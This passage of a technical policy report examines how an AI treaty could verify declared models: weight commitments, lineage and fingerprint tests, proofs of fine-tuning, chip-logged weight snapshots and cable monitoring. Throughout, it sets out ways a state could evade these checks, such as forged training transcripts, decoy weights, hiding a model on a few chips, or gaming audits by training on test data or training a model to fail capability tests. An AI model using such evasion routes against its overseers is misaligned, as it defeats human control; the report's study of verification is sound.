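If a log has signed for a certificate and can't later prove that it included it, Laurie and colleagues count this as evidence that the log is not working correctly. A treaty probably needs a similar rule for missing weight files. If losing a file carried a lighter penalty than running a forbidden model, violators would lose files deliberately whenever inspectors got close. The objection is that the rule would sometimes punish a government for an accident, when the governments involved already suspect each other.

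Accidents should be rare because the key is small enough to copy to several places, though the parties would have to agree on who holds the copies. A tree also limits the damage. If a failed disk destroys 1% of the leaves, the other 99% can still be opened.

Storage becomes a burden mainly if the treaty covers every checkpoint. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that saving the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model after each of 100 training steps takes 81 TB, which they consider modest for a large cluster. A developer could save fewer checkpoints and recreate the others by repeating the training exactly, but the chips would have to give identical results each time. They report that ensuring this added 1.6 to 8.2% overhead when training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. Their figures for the larger model are estimates.

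### Commitments made too late

A commitment does not show when it was made. Including a random number from the inspectors, as in the escrow, establishes the earliest date it could have been made, and a signed timestamp from the recipient establishes the latest.

These two dates apply to the commitment, and the model may be much older. A state could run a model in secret from January and make a valid commitment to it in June. The commitment cannot show that the file did not exist earlier. But if a chip had logged a piece of the same model in March, the June commitment would help prove that the state declared it late.

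A company can also cheat an audit if it sees the auditor's test data before it commits to a model. In the attack Luck and colleagues describe, the company builds a training set from the test examples with correct labels, surrounds them with near-copies that have wrong labels, and then trains honestly. In one version, the model was more than 99% accurate on the auditor's data and less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source, even though the cryptography worked as designed. Six of the nine earlier audit schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. Their proofs cover decision trees, a simple kind of model, and their evidence for neural networks is preliminary. A treaty that tests for dangerous abilities would face the reverse problem, since a Prover who knew the questions could train its model to fail them.

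Their solution is to draw the test data only after the company has committed. Other designs follow the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the auditor sign the final hash of the training record before anyone reveals the random seed that selects which steps to check. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests in its *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) that a state without a treaty partner could use a public random number generator to choose which missile silos to show empty.

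### What binding proves

A successful opening proves that the file in the secured room is the one the Prover committed to, with every weight unchanged, but it doesn't prove how the weights were produced. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) puts the initial weights and hashes of the training data into a signed hash tree, but the inspector still has to repeat the training for a complete check.

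An opening also doesn't prove that any chip has ever loaded the file. In a draft specification submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes a similar gap in today's model signing, which protects stored files but doesn't cover a running system's outputs. A state could keep models A to E in a vault, open the commitment to each correctly on request, and run model F in its data centres.

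## When a modified model still counts as the declared one

Suppose an inspector finds that the hash of the model a chip was running matches no declared model, and the state says the chip was running model C after a minor update. That could easily be true, because developers seldom run the exact file that training produced. They round the weights to save memory, fix faults, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further for a new task). Each change produces a new hash, so the mismatch alone can't show whether the update was minor.

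Counting the new numbers doesn't settle it either. A common cheap way to fine-tune is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted table is

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA,

where B and A are two thin tables, r is their narrow dimension and α is a fixed scaling number. For a table with 16,384 rows and columns and r = 8, the adapter has about 262,000 numbers, or 0.1% of the table's 268 million. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, ran 100 steps of this kind of training on a model with 7 billion parameters. It took about six minutes on one graphics card. A much longer run would still fall far below the threshold for compute accounting.

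### Why the distance between weights is a poor guide

The effect of a small change to a model's weights depends mostly on the change's direction, so a treaty would have trouble deciding which changes to tolerate by measuring how far the weights have moved. Let y be some output, such as the score a model gives to one answer. Let g be the list of y's sensitivities to each of the n weights, and δ the list of changes to those weights. For small changes, y moves by about g·δ. If δ is random, the typical movement is |g||δ|/√n. If someone aims a δ of the same size along g, the movement is |g||δ|, which is √n times as large, or a million times for a model with a trillion weights.

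Rounding errors are close to random, which helps explain why a rounded model usually behaves much like the original. But a distance limit loose enough to allow rounding would also allow a change of the same size chosen to alter the model's behavior. The factor of a million is a worst case for one output, and real fine-tuning would fall well short of it. I still would not defend any particular distance as safe.

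The distance between two sets of weights can also be large when the models behave identically. If an operator renumbers the units inside a layer and reorders the connecting weights to match, the model computes the same outputs, but a position-by-position comparison finds two very different files. According to the overview in *Who Built This Model?* (2026), recent methods for tracing models therefore look for signatures in the weights that survive such transformations.

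### Testing for common descent

A lineage test provides evidence of whether one model descends from another, and some tests do this by comparing weights. *modelDNA* (2026) mainly uses the spread of the weights in each layer's attention tables, the part of a model that relates the words of a text to each other. The layer-by-layer pattern of this spread typically has a correlation above 0.9 between a model and its derivative, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 between unrelated models.

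In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models started training from separate random weights. Under stated assumptions about architecture and training, they simulate alternative copies of the models that would be equally likely if the two were independent. They then count how often the copies look as similar as the real pair, which gives an exact probability of seeing such similarity by chance. The test identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 public models, and it kept working after long fine-tuning. However, a positive result shows only that two models share an origin, so the test can't distinguish a parent and child from two models fine-tuned separately from one base.

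When a tester can't see the weights, it has to compare answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same T random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and several control models. The similarity score is

μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / T,

where a token is a word or piece of a word. The test declares a link only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control. On more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, it had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. In other words, 5 to 10 of every 100 links it reported were wrong, and it missed 10 to 20 of every 100 real derivatives. A state with 100 legitimate derivatives would have to explain away 10 to 20 false alarms if those rates carried over.

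Tests of whether one model derives from another might not carry over to treaty verification. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade the test, and they acknowledge that models trained on similar data can look related when they aren't. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

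Owners can also plant a fingerprint, a hidden response that identifies their model later. In *EverTracer* (2025), the planted fingerprint's success rate fell below 30% after three of the four kinds of pruning (deleting parts of a model) tested. A broader score stayed above 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation from other models. The paper treats this as a reliable signal. It may be enough to start a licence dispute, but it seems weak evidence for accusing a government of breaking a treaty. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares attention patterns inside the models, reports stable results after fine-tuning, pruning and merging, but the tester needs access to those patterns.

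Most of this research concerns stolen or relabelled models, where the suspect denies any relationship to the original. Under a treaty, the operator might instead claim one. A state could fine-tune declared model C into a forbidden model, and a lineage test would still correctly link it to C. Evading the test matters more when the Verifier is looking for descendants of a banned model, and *modelDNA* notes that attacks have defeated fingerprints previously believed robust.

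The table applies these methods to the main kinds of derivative model. Where no measured result covers a case, the entry is a judgment based on how the method works.

| What the operator runs | Exact hash | Weight distance | Lineage test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower-precision copy | Fails, unless the inspector repeats the rounding | Small | Should find the link |
| Base with an adapter added at run time | Base matches; adapter needs its own hash | Zero for the base | Should find the link |
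| Fine-tuned weights | Fails | Usually small | Usually finds the link |
| Merge of several models | Fails, unless the inspector repeats the merge | Depends on the mixture | Often finds a link; may not recover all parents |
| Small random changes | Fails | Small | Should find the link |
| Distilled model | Fails | Not meaningful | Fails on weights; unreliable on outputs |
| Same weights, new prompts or tools | Matches | Zero | Finds the link on weights |

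Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often as a weighted average. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests merges in which a fingerprinted model's share ranges from 10% to 90%, in steps of 10 percentage points. A treaty that counted a merged model as the declared one would have to set a minimum share, and no share is an obvious cutoff. Methods that reconstruct family trees of models also still fail on undocumented merges, according to *modelDNA*.

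A distilled model learns to imitate another model's outputs, so it may share no weights with that model. *modelDNA* therefore describes distillation as invisible to any examination of weights. The simplest rule for a declared list is to treat a distilled model as a new model, whichever model it imitates. An honest developer would then declare it, but the rule would not help find a distilled model that a developer left off the list.

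### Three rules for deciding identity

Under the **same-bits** rule, a model is the declared one only if every weight is identical. Inspectors can apply the rule without judging the purpose of a change, and there is little to argue about once the treaty fixes a file layout. But it also rejects rounded copies, renumbered models and models with one flipped bit, all of which may be harmless.

The rule also accepts declared weights when they run in a more dangerous system. An operator can attach a search engine, a laboratory planning program or a new system prompt (standing instructions) without changing the weights. *From Bits to Beliefs* treats a changed system prompt as a disturbance that a fingerprint should survive. That is sensible for proving ownership, but this change may be exactly what matters under a treaty. The Prover could also commit to its tools and instructions, although these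 probably change more often than weights, and nobody can list users' questions in advance.

Adapters create a simpler loophole. If inspectors hash only the base model's large weight tables, an undeclared adapter can be loaded into memory alongside them and every hash will still match. The "same bits" requirement therefore has to cover all the weights that the chip uses.

**Derived by permitted steps.** A second rule would accept a new file if the Prover can show it was made from a declared model using only operations on an approved list. The inspectors' equipment can repeat the operations and compare hashes, as with the rounding rule for lower-precision copies. This works for a renumbering, for a merge of two declared models in stated proportions, and even for random noise if the Prover recorded the random seed.

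Fine-tuning can let a forbidden model pass the rule. Suppose the approved list allows LoRA, and a state uses it to train model C on detailed instructions for making a pathogen. Every step is valid, so the result counts as permitted unless the treaty also restricts the data. *ReplayAudit* states that its audit cannot detect harmful data that the developer openly committed.

A limit on the computing used for updates would have to count from the declared base, not from the previous version. Otherwise, if each update may use 1% of the computing that went into the original training, a hundred successive updates may use as much as the original. Some harmless models would also fail the rule, such as one that a developer trained properly but whose records are incomplete.

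The **same measured behaviour** rule compares performance and ignores the file's history. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to apply it without revealing the weights. The auditor chooses a measure and an acceptable range for the score, then picks the test texts after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer returns a score with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model obtained it. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and the score is in the range.

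An unrelated, undeclared model could fall in the same range. So could a derivative with one dangerous skill that the texts didn't touch, because an average over a thousand texts barely moves when the answer to one of them changes. The rule could also reject a version of model C that someone had retrained to answer in Finnish or to refuse more requests. Tests like this are a bad way to identify a model, though they are useful for deciding whether one is acceptable, which a later section covers.

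I think a treaty should use the same-bits rule to identify the running file, and derivation to decide how much new scrutiny it needs. Neither rule corrects a poor choice of what to forbid. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified technical limit needs separate analysis of whether it addresses the risk that worried the parties.

### What a developer can prove about fine-tuning

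The second rule requires evidence that fine-tuning happened as declared. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, since renamed VeriLoRA, that proves a LoRA fine-tuning step was performed correctly without revealing the weights or the training data.

1. The developer commits to the values in the computation and converts them to whole numbers, since the proofs use exact arithmetic modulo a large prime.
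2. Most of the work in a training step is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum. A procedure called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to a claim about one random point, in n short rounds. A false sum has a negligible chance of surviving.
3. Some functions in the model are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. For these, the developer proves that every pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct pairs.
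4. The proof covers the model's answer, the calculation of how to adjust the adapter, and the adjustment itself.

Proving one step on a single training example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds.

A real fine-tuning run has many steps, and each step uses several examples. At 249 seconds per example, proving a run of 1,000 steps with 32 examples each would take one chip about 92 days for the 13-billion-parameter model. This estimate assumes that proving time grows in proportion to the number of examples, and it excludes the time for commitments. Many chips could share the work, but the models likely to concern treaty parties are much larger, and fine-tuning them may change all the weights, which is harder to prove than changing an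 adapter.

No later system has clearly superseded VeriLoRA. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured it again in November 2026, in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, though Wang also worked on VeriLoRA, so the measurement isn't independent. Proving one training step for a 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds at an input length of 2,048 tokens, and they put the general overhead at about a thousand times the training step alone. Checking took 14–31% of proving time, which implies at least 45 seconds for that longest case, so the earlier figure of under 4 seconds doesn't hold for long inputs.

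Their measurements do suggest a way to avoid some repeated work. LoRA keeps the base weights frozen, so the developer can commit to them once and reuse the commitment at every step. Opening that commitment took about 12 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter model, regardless of input length. This approach suits a treaty in which many derivatives share one declared base.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much faster proofs, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds a step. Its system also combines the steps into one 4–6 MB certificate for the whole run and ties each batch of data to a committed list of sources with quotas, which is closer to what a treaty would need. However, Xia and colleagues could find no model size for these results when they surveyed the work, so the speed is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

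Liang and colleagues' proof doesn't involve the training steps, so the proving time doesn't grow with the length of training. Proving a score for a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens took 131 seconds, counting only the operations their prototype covers. But the proof gives no evidence that the model descends from a declared one. It also applies to a whole-number copy of the weights, so a treaty would need a way to link that copy to the file on the chips.

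The whole-number problem affects the training proofs too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that existing systems prove a fixed-point version of the computation, not the floating-point arithmetic that chips perform. The two can produce slightly different weights, and therefore different hashes. Unless the operator runs the weights from the proof, the proof describes a slightly different model from the one running. Their own proposal would prove the floating-point arithmetic, but it is still a design and doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, a form of later training that rewards good outputs. They consider this training increasingly important to the abilities of leading models.

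They also call the original training run the root of trust for every derivative. Even a flawless proof of fine-tuning shows only that model C2 came from model C. If nobody has checked C, the uncertainty about it also applies to C2.

Repeating a sample of the training takes much less computation than proving it. In *ReplayAudit*, the developer commits to a record of every step and saves the model's complete training state at intervals. After the developer seals the records, the auditor picks steps at random, loads the nearest earlier state and runs the training again from there. In experiments on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched the originals bit for bit. Each replayed step took about 3.6 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. In one trial, the auditor caught a false report in which the developer had recorded an update of size zero.

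To get these savings, the auditor needs matching hardware and software. The auditor must also see the weights and data, so between rival states the replay would have to happen on a trusted cluster. Training a 7-billion-parameter model was 13–50% slower with the recording and exact arithmetic. Sampling can also easily miss a few altered steps. If 5 of 200 steps are false, a random sample of 10 includes at least one of them only 23% of the time.

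Xia, Xu and Wang tried to improve those odds by checking steps with unusual training statistics more often. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% when the developer had skipped updates, because the skipped steps didn't look unusual. A state that knew the selection rule could try to make its violations look ordinary.

### Declaring every version or only a base

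A treaty could require a separate entry for every derivative. If a country had 200 developers that each released a new version every week, they would add 10,400 entries a year, which a hash tree could easily handle. Approving the versions would be harder. If each one needed two weeks of safety tests, no developer could keep to a weekly schedule, and an urgent security fix would wait in the same queue as every other release.

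The alternative is to declare a base model and a limit on modification that inspectors can check. A cap on fine-tuning compute would be hard to enforce because operators could easily omit a six-minute run on one GPU from their records. A restriction on training data would be closer to the real concern, but someone would have to examine the data to enforce it. The easiest limit to inspect is on the form of the modification. Operators could add only adapters of a certain size and would have to keep them separate from the base. Inspectors would then match the base exactly and hash the adapter on its own. If an operator merged the two for speed, the inspectors' equipment could repeat the merge to check the result. These checks would account for the files, but even a small adapter could give the model a forbidden capability.

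A compromise would be to record every version automatically at release, along with its parent and the operation that produced it. The Verifier would have every base model tested in full, plus a random sample of derivatives chosen after the developers had committed to those derivatives. If 1% of the 10,400 versions were forbidden, a sample of 300 a year would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one version were forbidden, the chance would be about 3%, and the state could have been using it for months before it was tested.

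## Weight snapshots logged by chips

To match a running model to the declared set, inspectors need evidence that the chips recorded before the operator knew which moment inspectors would ask about. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to collect such evidence to detect forbidden training runs. The design needs only a small change to check running models against a declared set.

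### How a chip would log its weights

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so its operator splits the weights into pieces, called shards, and puts one on each chip. During training, each chip updates its shard after every step, so its memory always holds a current piece of the model, which Shavit's scheme records.

1. At every tick of the chip's clock, its firmware (built-in low-level software) has a tiny chance of pausing the chip. The pauses therefore come at random times. If they followed a schedule, the Prover could swap in harmless weights just before each one.
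2. The firmware copies the shard to the ordinary processor that works alongside the chip, which saves it in the Prover's own storage.
3. The firmware also hashes the shard. It either keeps the hash in a part of the chip that only firmware can write to, or signs the hash with the chip's secret key and sends it to a server the Verifier trusts. In the second version, the chip stays paused until the server confirms receipt.
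4. Later, the Prover has to produce the shard behind the hash, and a record of the training that led to it. A trusted cluster checks both, so the Verifier doesn't see the weights.

A chip's owner has unlimited physical access to it and could disable the logging. Shavit accepts that a well-resourced state could do this, but he expects most such attacks to leave visible damage. Inspectors therefore take a random sample of chips, check each serial number, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering. A state that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data centres could remove any storage from the chips and send them to a neutral site. These checks all rely on the firmware not having been secretly altered, which a later section discusses.

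Chips in a training run work in step, so one paused chip can delay thousands of others. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 16,000 chips are training a model and each pauses for one second every ten days. That makes 1,600 pauses a day, and if no two overlap, the run loses nearly 2% of its time. More frequent snapshots make cheating easier to catch, but the added delay makes the scheme harder to accept.

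### From training runs to a declared set

While discussing chips that do something other than training, Shavit calls inference a "particularly straightforward" case in a footnote, because the firmware could record the model's weights and inspectors could verify them later in a similar way.

With a declared set of models, snapshots taken while a finished model answers questions are simpler to check than those taken during training. Training changes the weights at every step, so a snapshot will rarely match a committed file, and the Prover has to explain where it came from. A finished model's weights stay the same while it answers questions, so inspectors can check whether a snapshot exactly matches part of a committed file, as in the hypothetical checks with models A to E. The Prover doesn't need to save a copy of each snapshot.

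The Prover would also have to account for each model's training only once, however many chips run it. Baker and colleagues list a similar rule as a possible check, requiring a model used for large-scale inference to have a declared training history.

The hashes take up very little space. A million chips that each log one snapshot every ten days produce 100,000 hashes a day, or 3.2 MB at 32 bytes each. If the chips sent them all to the Verifier's server, inspectors' equipment could check each one against the declared set. Physical inspections would then serve mainly to catch chips whose owners had interfered with the logging.

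Shavit's scheme does not cover the spread of finished models. Once a forbidden model exists, somebody can copy it undetectably. They can also run it on consumer graphics cards, because inference needs much less communication between chips than training does. His firmware would be installed only on specialised data-centre chips, and he considers monitoring people's personal computers unacceptable.

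### How many chips inspectors need to sample

Suppose the chips keep their logs until an inspector reads them. The Verifier then has to find at least one chip that took part in the forbidden run and logged a snapshot of it. Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · (Tₘ / T)

The symbols have these meanings:

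- s is the number of chips inspected per monitoring period.
- p is the probability of catching the run that the Verifier wants to achieve.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can do in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the total number of chips the Prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip logs per day.
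- Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days, which is also the longest the Verifier is willing to wait after the run ends.

The run uses H/(a·T) chips, so the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part is H/(a·T·C). A chip that took part has at least one relevant snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ), because the snapshots come at random and average f·Tₘ per period. The product of these two probabilities, q, is the chance that a randomly chosen chip has a relevant snapshot. Inspectors look at s·T/Tₘ chips over the whole run, and the chance that none of these chips has a relevant snapshot is (1 − q)^(s·T/Tₘ). Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the formula.

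In one of Shavit's examples, a Prover owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and carries out a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP over a year. The run uses about 314 chips. Each chip logs 0.1 snapshots a day, so a chip in the run has a 95% chance of logging at least one in a 30-day period. To catch the run with 90% probability, inspectors need to sample 771 chips a year, or about 64 a month.

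By the same formula, if a country had one million of the same chips and a run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP over a year, the run would use about 15,900 chips, and inspectors would need to sample only about 152 chips a year. The number falls because the run takes up 1.6% of the chips instead of 0.3%. A run the size of GPT-3's (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP) in a country with 100,000 chips would require 24,300 inspections a year, which is nearly a quarter of all the chips. Sampling therefore works better when a run takes up a larger share of a country's chips.

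A snapshot taken before a training run passes the treaty's limit doesn't incriminate the Prover, who could have stopped there. H therefore has to be the computing done after that point, and Shavit promises detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. A treaty could compensate by setting H to half its real limit, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

A Prover might try to avoid detection by changing how many chips it uses and how long the run lasts. Using fewer chips for longer makes each inspection less likely to include one of them, but it also gives inspectors more periods in which to look. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run lasts 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection, because the same total number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

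Spreading a run across several companies is a better way to cheat, because an audit of any one company would cover only a small part of it. Shavit proposes sampling all the world's chips as a single stock. Assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. Faster chips and more efficient training methods would require more inspections, because fewer chips would then be needed to produce a given ability.

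Shavit gives no figures for inference, so the figures below were calculated for this report. They are based on his snapshot rate and 30-day period, with a target of a 90% chance of detection. The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise any snapshot of an undeclared model.

| How the Prover runs the undeclared model | Chips to sample |
| --- | --- |
| On the same 1% of chips all month | 242 |
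| The same amount of work, rotated over all chips | 77 |
| On 1% of chips for a single day | About 2,400 |
| On 0.01% of chips all month | About 24,000 |

Rotating the undeclared model among chips makes the Prover easier to catch, because it leaves snapshots on more chips and inspectors need to find only one. If the model stays on 1% of the chips, each of those chips logs about three snapshots of it. If it moves around, the same number of snapshots is spread over nearly 3% of the chips.

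The last two rows of the table are more worrying. A state with a million chips could keep an undeclared model on 100 of them all month, and inspectors would have to examine about 24,000 chips to have a 90% chance of finding it. One hundred chips could be enough for a small team to use a very capable model. Taking snapshots daily instead of every ten days would help detect brief use, reducing the inspections needed in the single-day case from 2,400 to about 360. It would hardly help inspectors find the 100 chips, because each already has a 95% chance of logging a snapshot during the month.

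### Training transcripts and how to fake them

The Verifier also needs to know how the declared models were trained. Shavit proposes that the Prover keep a training transcript for every run, containing the run's settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints saved along the way.

The trusted cluster would repeat only a few short segments of the run, as in *ReplayAudit*. *ReplayAudit* got exact matches, but Shavit expected small hardware errors to make two runs with the same data diverge, so his cluster would accept a result that is close enough. The chip's owner therefore keeps a copy of the shard as well as its hash, so that the cluster can confirm that the copy matches the hash exactly and then check whether the repeated training comes close to the copy.

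A dishonest Prover would look for an innocent transcript that leads to the same shard. It could claim that the shard was the random starting values of a model it had not yet trained. It could also report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Shavit would block both tricks by requiring every run to start from values that the Verifier can regenerate from a short seed using a public method. He also suggests that the Prover commit to its data and settings before training begins, when nobody knows which weights the chips will log.

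Earlier research on proof of learning addressed an easier problem, in which someone who trained a model has to prove it when a thief claims the credit. The thief doesn't have the real training transcript and gains little by spending more on a forgery than the training cost. A state hiding a forbidden run, however, has the real transcript and might be willing to spend twice the training cost on a forgery. Shavit defined what a secure protocol would have to achieve against such a state, but left finding one to others.

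Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, took up the problem later in 2023. They found that a language model briefly remembers the texts it has just trained on. For a text d and weights W, they measure this as

M(d, W) = (average loss on texts kept out of training) − (loss on d),

where the loss is a score for how badly the model predicts a text. In an honest run, M for a batch of data is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. To test a checkpoint, the Verifier runs the model on a small sample of the data, which is much cheaper than repeating the training.

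The test detected several kinds of forgery in experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. When the researchers faked checkpoints by blending two real ones, the usual pattern of memorization was missing. When they joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, the weights changed abruptly at the join, and the model no longer showed memorization of the data from before it. The test could also detect when the Prover had left out as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used.

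They also improved on Shavit's random initialization by taking the seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so if a forger changes a single bit of the data, the order changes completely. This makes it very hard to design a false dataset that leads to the right weights.

Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% of the compute used in the original training. This is little compute for a small model, but for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP it would keep about 2,500 H100 chips busy for a month, even at full speed. The trusted cluster could therefore be a large installation, even if it is small compared with the Prover's data centres.

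Extra data is harder to detect than missing data because the Verifier can't test whether a model has memorized texts that the Verifier has never seen. Adding 50% more data of the same kind to one segment moved the weights suspiciously far, as did adding 5% of a different kind, but a modest addition to a few segments would go unnoticed. This is a serious weakness for a treaty that bans certain training data, since a violator might only want to hide a fairly small collection of texts on making pathogens. The tests also miss small direct changes to the weights, and the seed method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training.

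Researchers have since found more ways to cheat. Baker and colleagues describe a program that looks like training code but overwrites the weights with values prepared in advance and hidden in the "data". They suggest checking the structure of the code and using compute accounting to limit how much computing the Prover has left for forgery. They list more than a dozen possible constraints like these but say it is unclear which would be enough. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to know that a given transcript is the only feasible one.

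Forged transcripts do less damage to a declared-model scheme than to Shavit's original scheme. If a chip is running undeclared model F, no transcript can make the hash of F's weights match the commitment to model C. But a forged transcript can give a forbidden model a false, harmless training history, so the Prover can declare the model openly and run it on any number of chips.

### Obstacles to logging

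Different programs keep a model's weights in different parts of a chip's memory, so the firmware must locate them. Shavit suggests that the firmware log the memory region the Prover identifies, along with a copy of the running code, so that inspectors can later check whether that region held the weights. A stricter option is to let chips run only code that a server trusted by the Verifier has already checked and signed.

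In a declared-model scheme, the Prover could keep a shard of model C as a decoy in the memory region it points to and run model F from another. Hashing the entire memory wouldn't solve this, because much of it changes constantly as a model handles requests. Inspectors would have to establish that the code computes with the weights it is supposed to use. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, since a Prover may disguise where its models and data are.

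AI chips also run climate models and other simulations, and their hashes would not match any in the declared set. Shavit saw no simple way to tell these jobs from AI training. One of his suggestions is to save snapshots of memory and code from every chip and work out afterwards what each job was. Baker and colleagues propose that the Prover save the state of a simulation at intervals, so that the Verifier can repeat random stretches of it. That seems workable, but the Prover would have to keep records for all of its computing, not just for AI.

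**Exempt chips.** Shavit thinks some chips will have to go without the logging firmware until someone solves the problem of other work. He would also like to spare schools and small research projects the cost. His guarantee therefore covers only the chips that the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor.

Even a small exemption could hide a forbidden run. In the example with a million chips, the run needed about 15,900. If the treaty exempted 2% of the chips, or 20,000, the whole run would fit on them, and the 152 inspections a year would never find it. Shavit suggests limiting the connections between exempt chips so that they can't train a large model together, though he doesn't work out how inspectors would confirm the limit. It would also be less effective against inference, which needs fewer connections.

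**Older chips.** By 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that the scheme needs. Governments may not be able to upgrade these chips, or even find them. Together, these chips set a minimum size for the training runs that the scheme can reliably detect. Shavit expected them to matter less as newer chips became faster, but their number has also grown. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. They calculate that replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

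Adding a second device might be cheaper. Shavit suggests permanently attaching an older chip to an ordinary processor that has the missing features and could manage the logging. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement, in which a secure processor sits next to the AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if someone opens it. They think one version could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. The added processor would still need a reliable way to read the chip's memory. Baker and colleagues think tapping the link between a chip and its memory from outside would be very difficult, because manufacturers package the two together and the link carries terabytes per second.

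### How far the idea has come

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that designing and introducing weight logging on chips would take one to five years. They rated its feasibility as medium, meaning it needs some new technology that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. They estimated one to three years for reliable checks on training transcripts. All these estimates assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. No government has started an effort on that scale, so the estimates are not forecasts of when either method will be ready.

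None of these researchers reports a chip that logs weight snapshots for a Verifier. Shavit presented his work as a high-level design with open problems, and Choi and colleagues tested only the transcript checks, on models of up to a billion parameters. Simpler versions of some parts exist. Nvidia has used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, and developers have released open-source software that produces a limited certificate linking a model to the code and data used to make it. Neither has had to withstand a government that owns the chips and wants to deceive a rival.

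## Checking a deployed system from its outputs and its memory

Logging weights on a chip requires firmware that today's AI chips don't have. Inspectors can still gather evidence without changing the chips, by recording the data that goes into and out of the machines and by sending the machines timed queries about what is in their memory.

### From a cable to a verdict

Cankaya's design for recording traffic assumes that a pod, a group of servers with a few hundred AI chips, can communicate with the outside only through a monitored cable. The whole model fits inside the pod, so the heavy traffic between chips stays inside it, and the cable carries mainly questions, answers and files. Suppose a user sends a question and declared model C answers it.

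1. A passive splitter copies the light in the cable. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, with no electronics in which either side could hide anything.
2. A network tap hashes the copied traffic in groups of packets, signs the hashes and sends them to the Verifier. It has no software to hack, and it can't tell where one answer ends and the next begins. It doesn't send timestamps either, because their last digits could carry hidden information.
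3. Another splitter shows the Prover everything the tap sends. The Prover hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. The Prover keeps the traffic, or a way to regenerate it exactly. It also writes a manifest, which says which hashes belong to which job.
5. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to a sealed room in the data centre. The Prover supplies the traffic behind those hashes and the details needed to repeat the work.
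6. The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, then runs model C on the question again. With a declared set, it would also check the weights against the commitment.
7. If all the clusters agree, they release the verdict.

The clusters are separate because Cankaya doubts that rival states could agree on a chip they both trust. But re-running a large model takes fast commercial chips, which the Verifier may not trust even in its own cluster. A small, simple device therefore sends those chips the question but withholds the recorded answer, so that a tampered chip can't copy it to fake a match. The device then compares the chips' answer with the recorded one.

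Nobody has built the whole system, but some parts exist. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy, timestamp and store its traffic. Researchers at Rice University have built a network switch that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing. Cankaya wants a hard-wired version, which nobody has made, and he knows of no commercial product that does the hashing. The closest precedents for the sealed room are devices that analyse radiation from a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only a pass or a fail.

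Cankaya's design requirements are that the equipment cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to install. Training would be harder to monitor than inference because many more chips exchange data at much higher speeds. The monitored group might have to include the whole training cluster.

### What a clean set of checks proves

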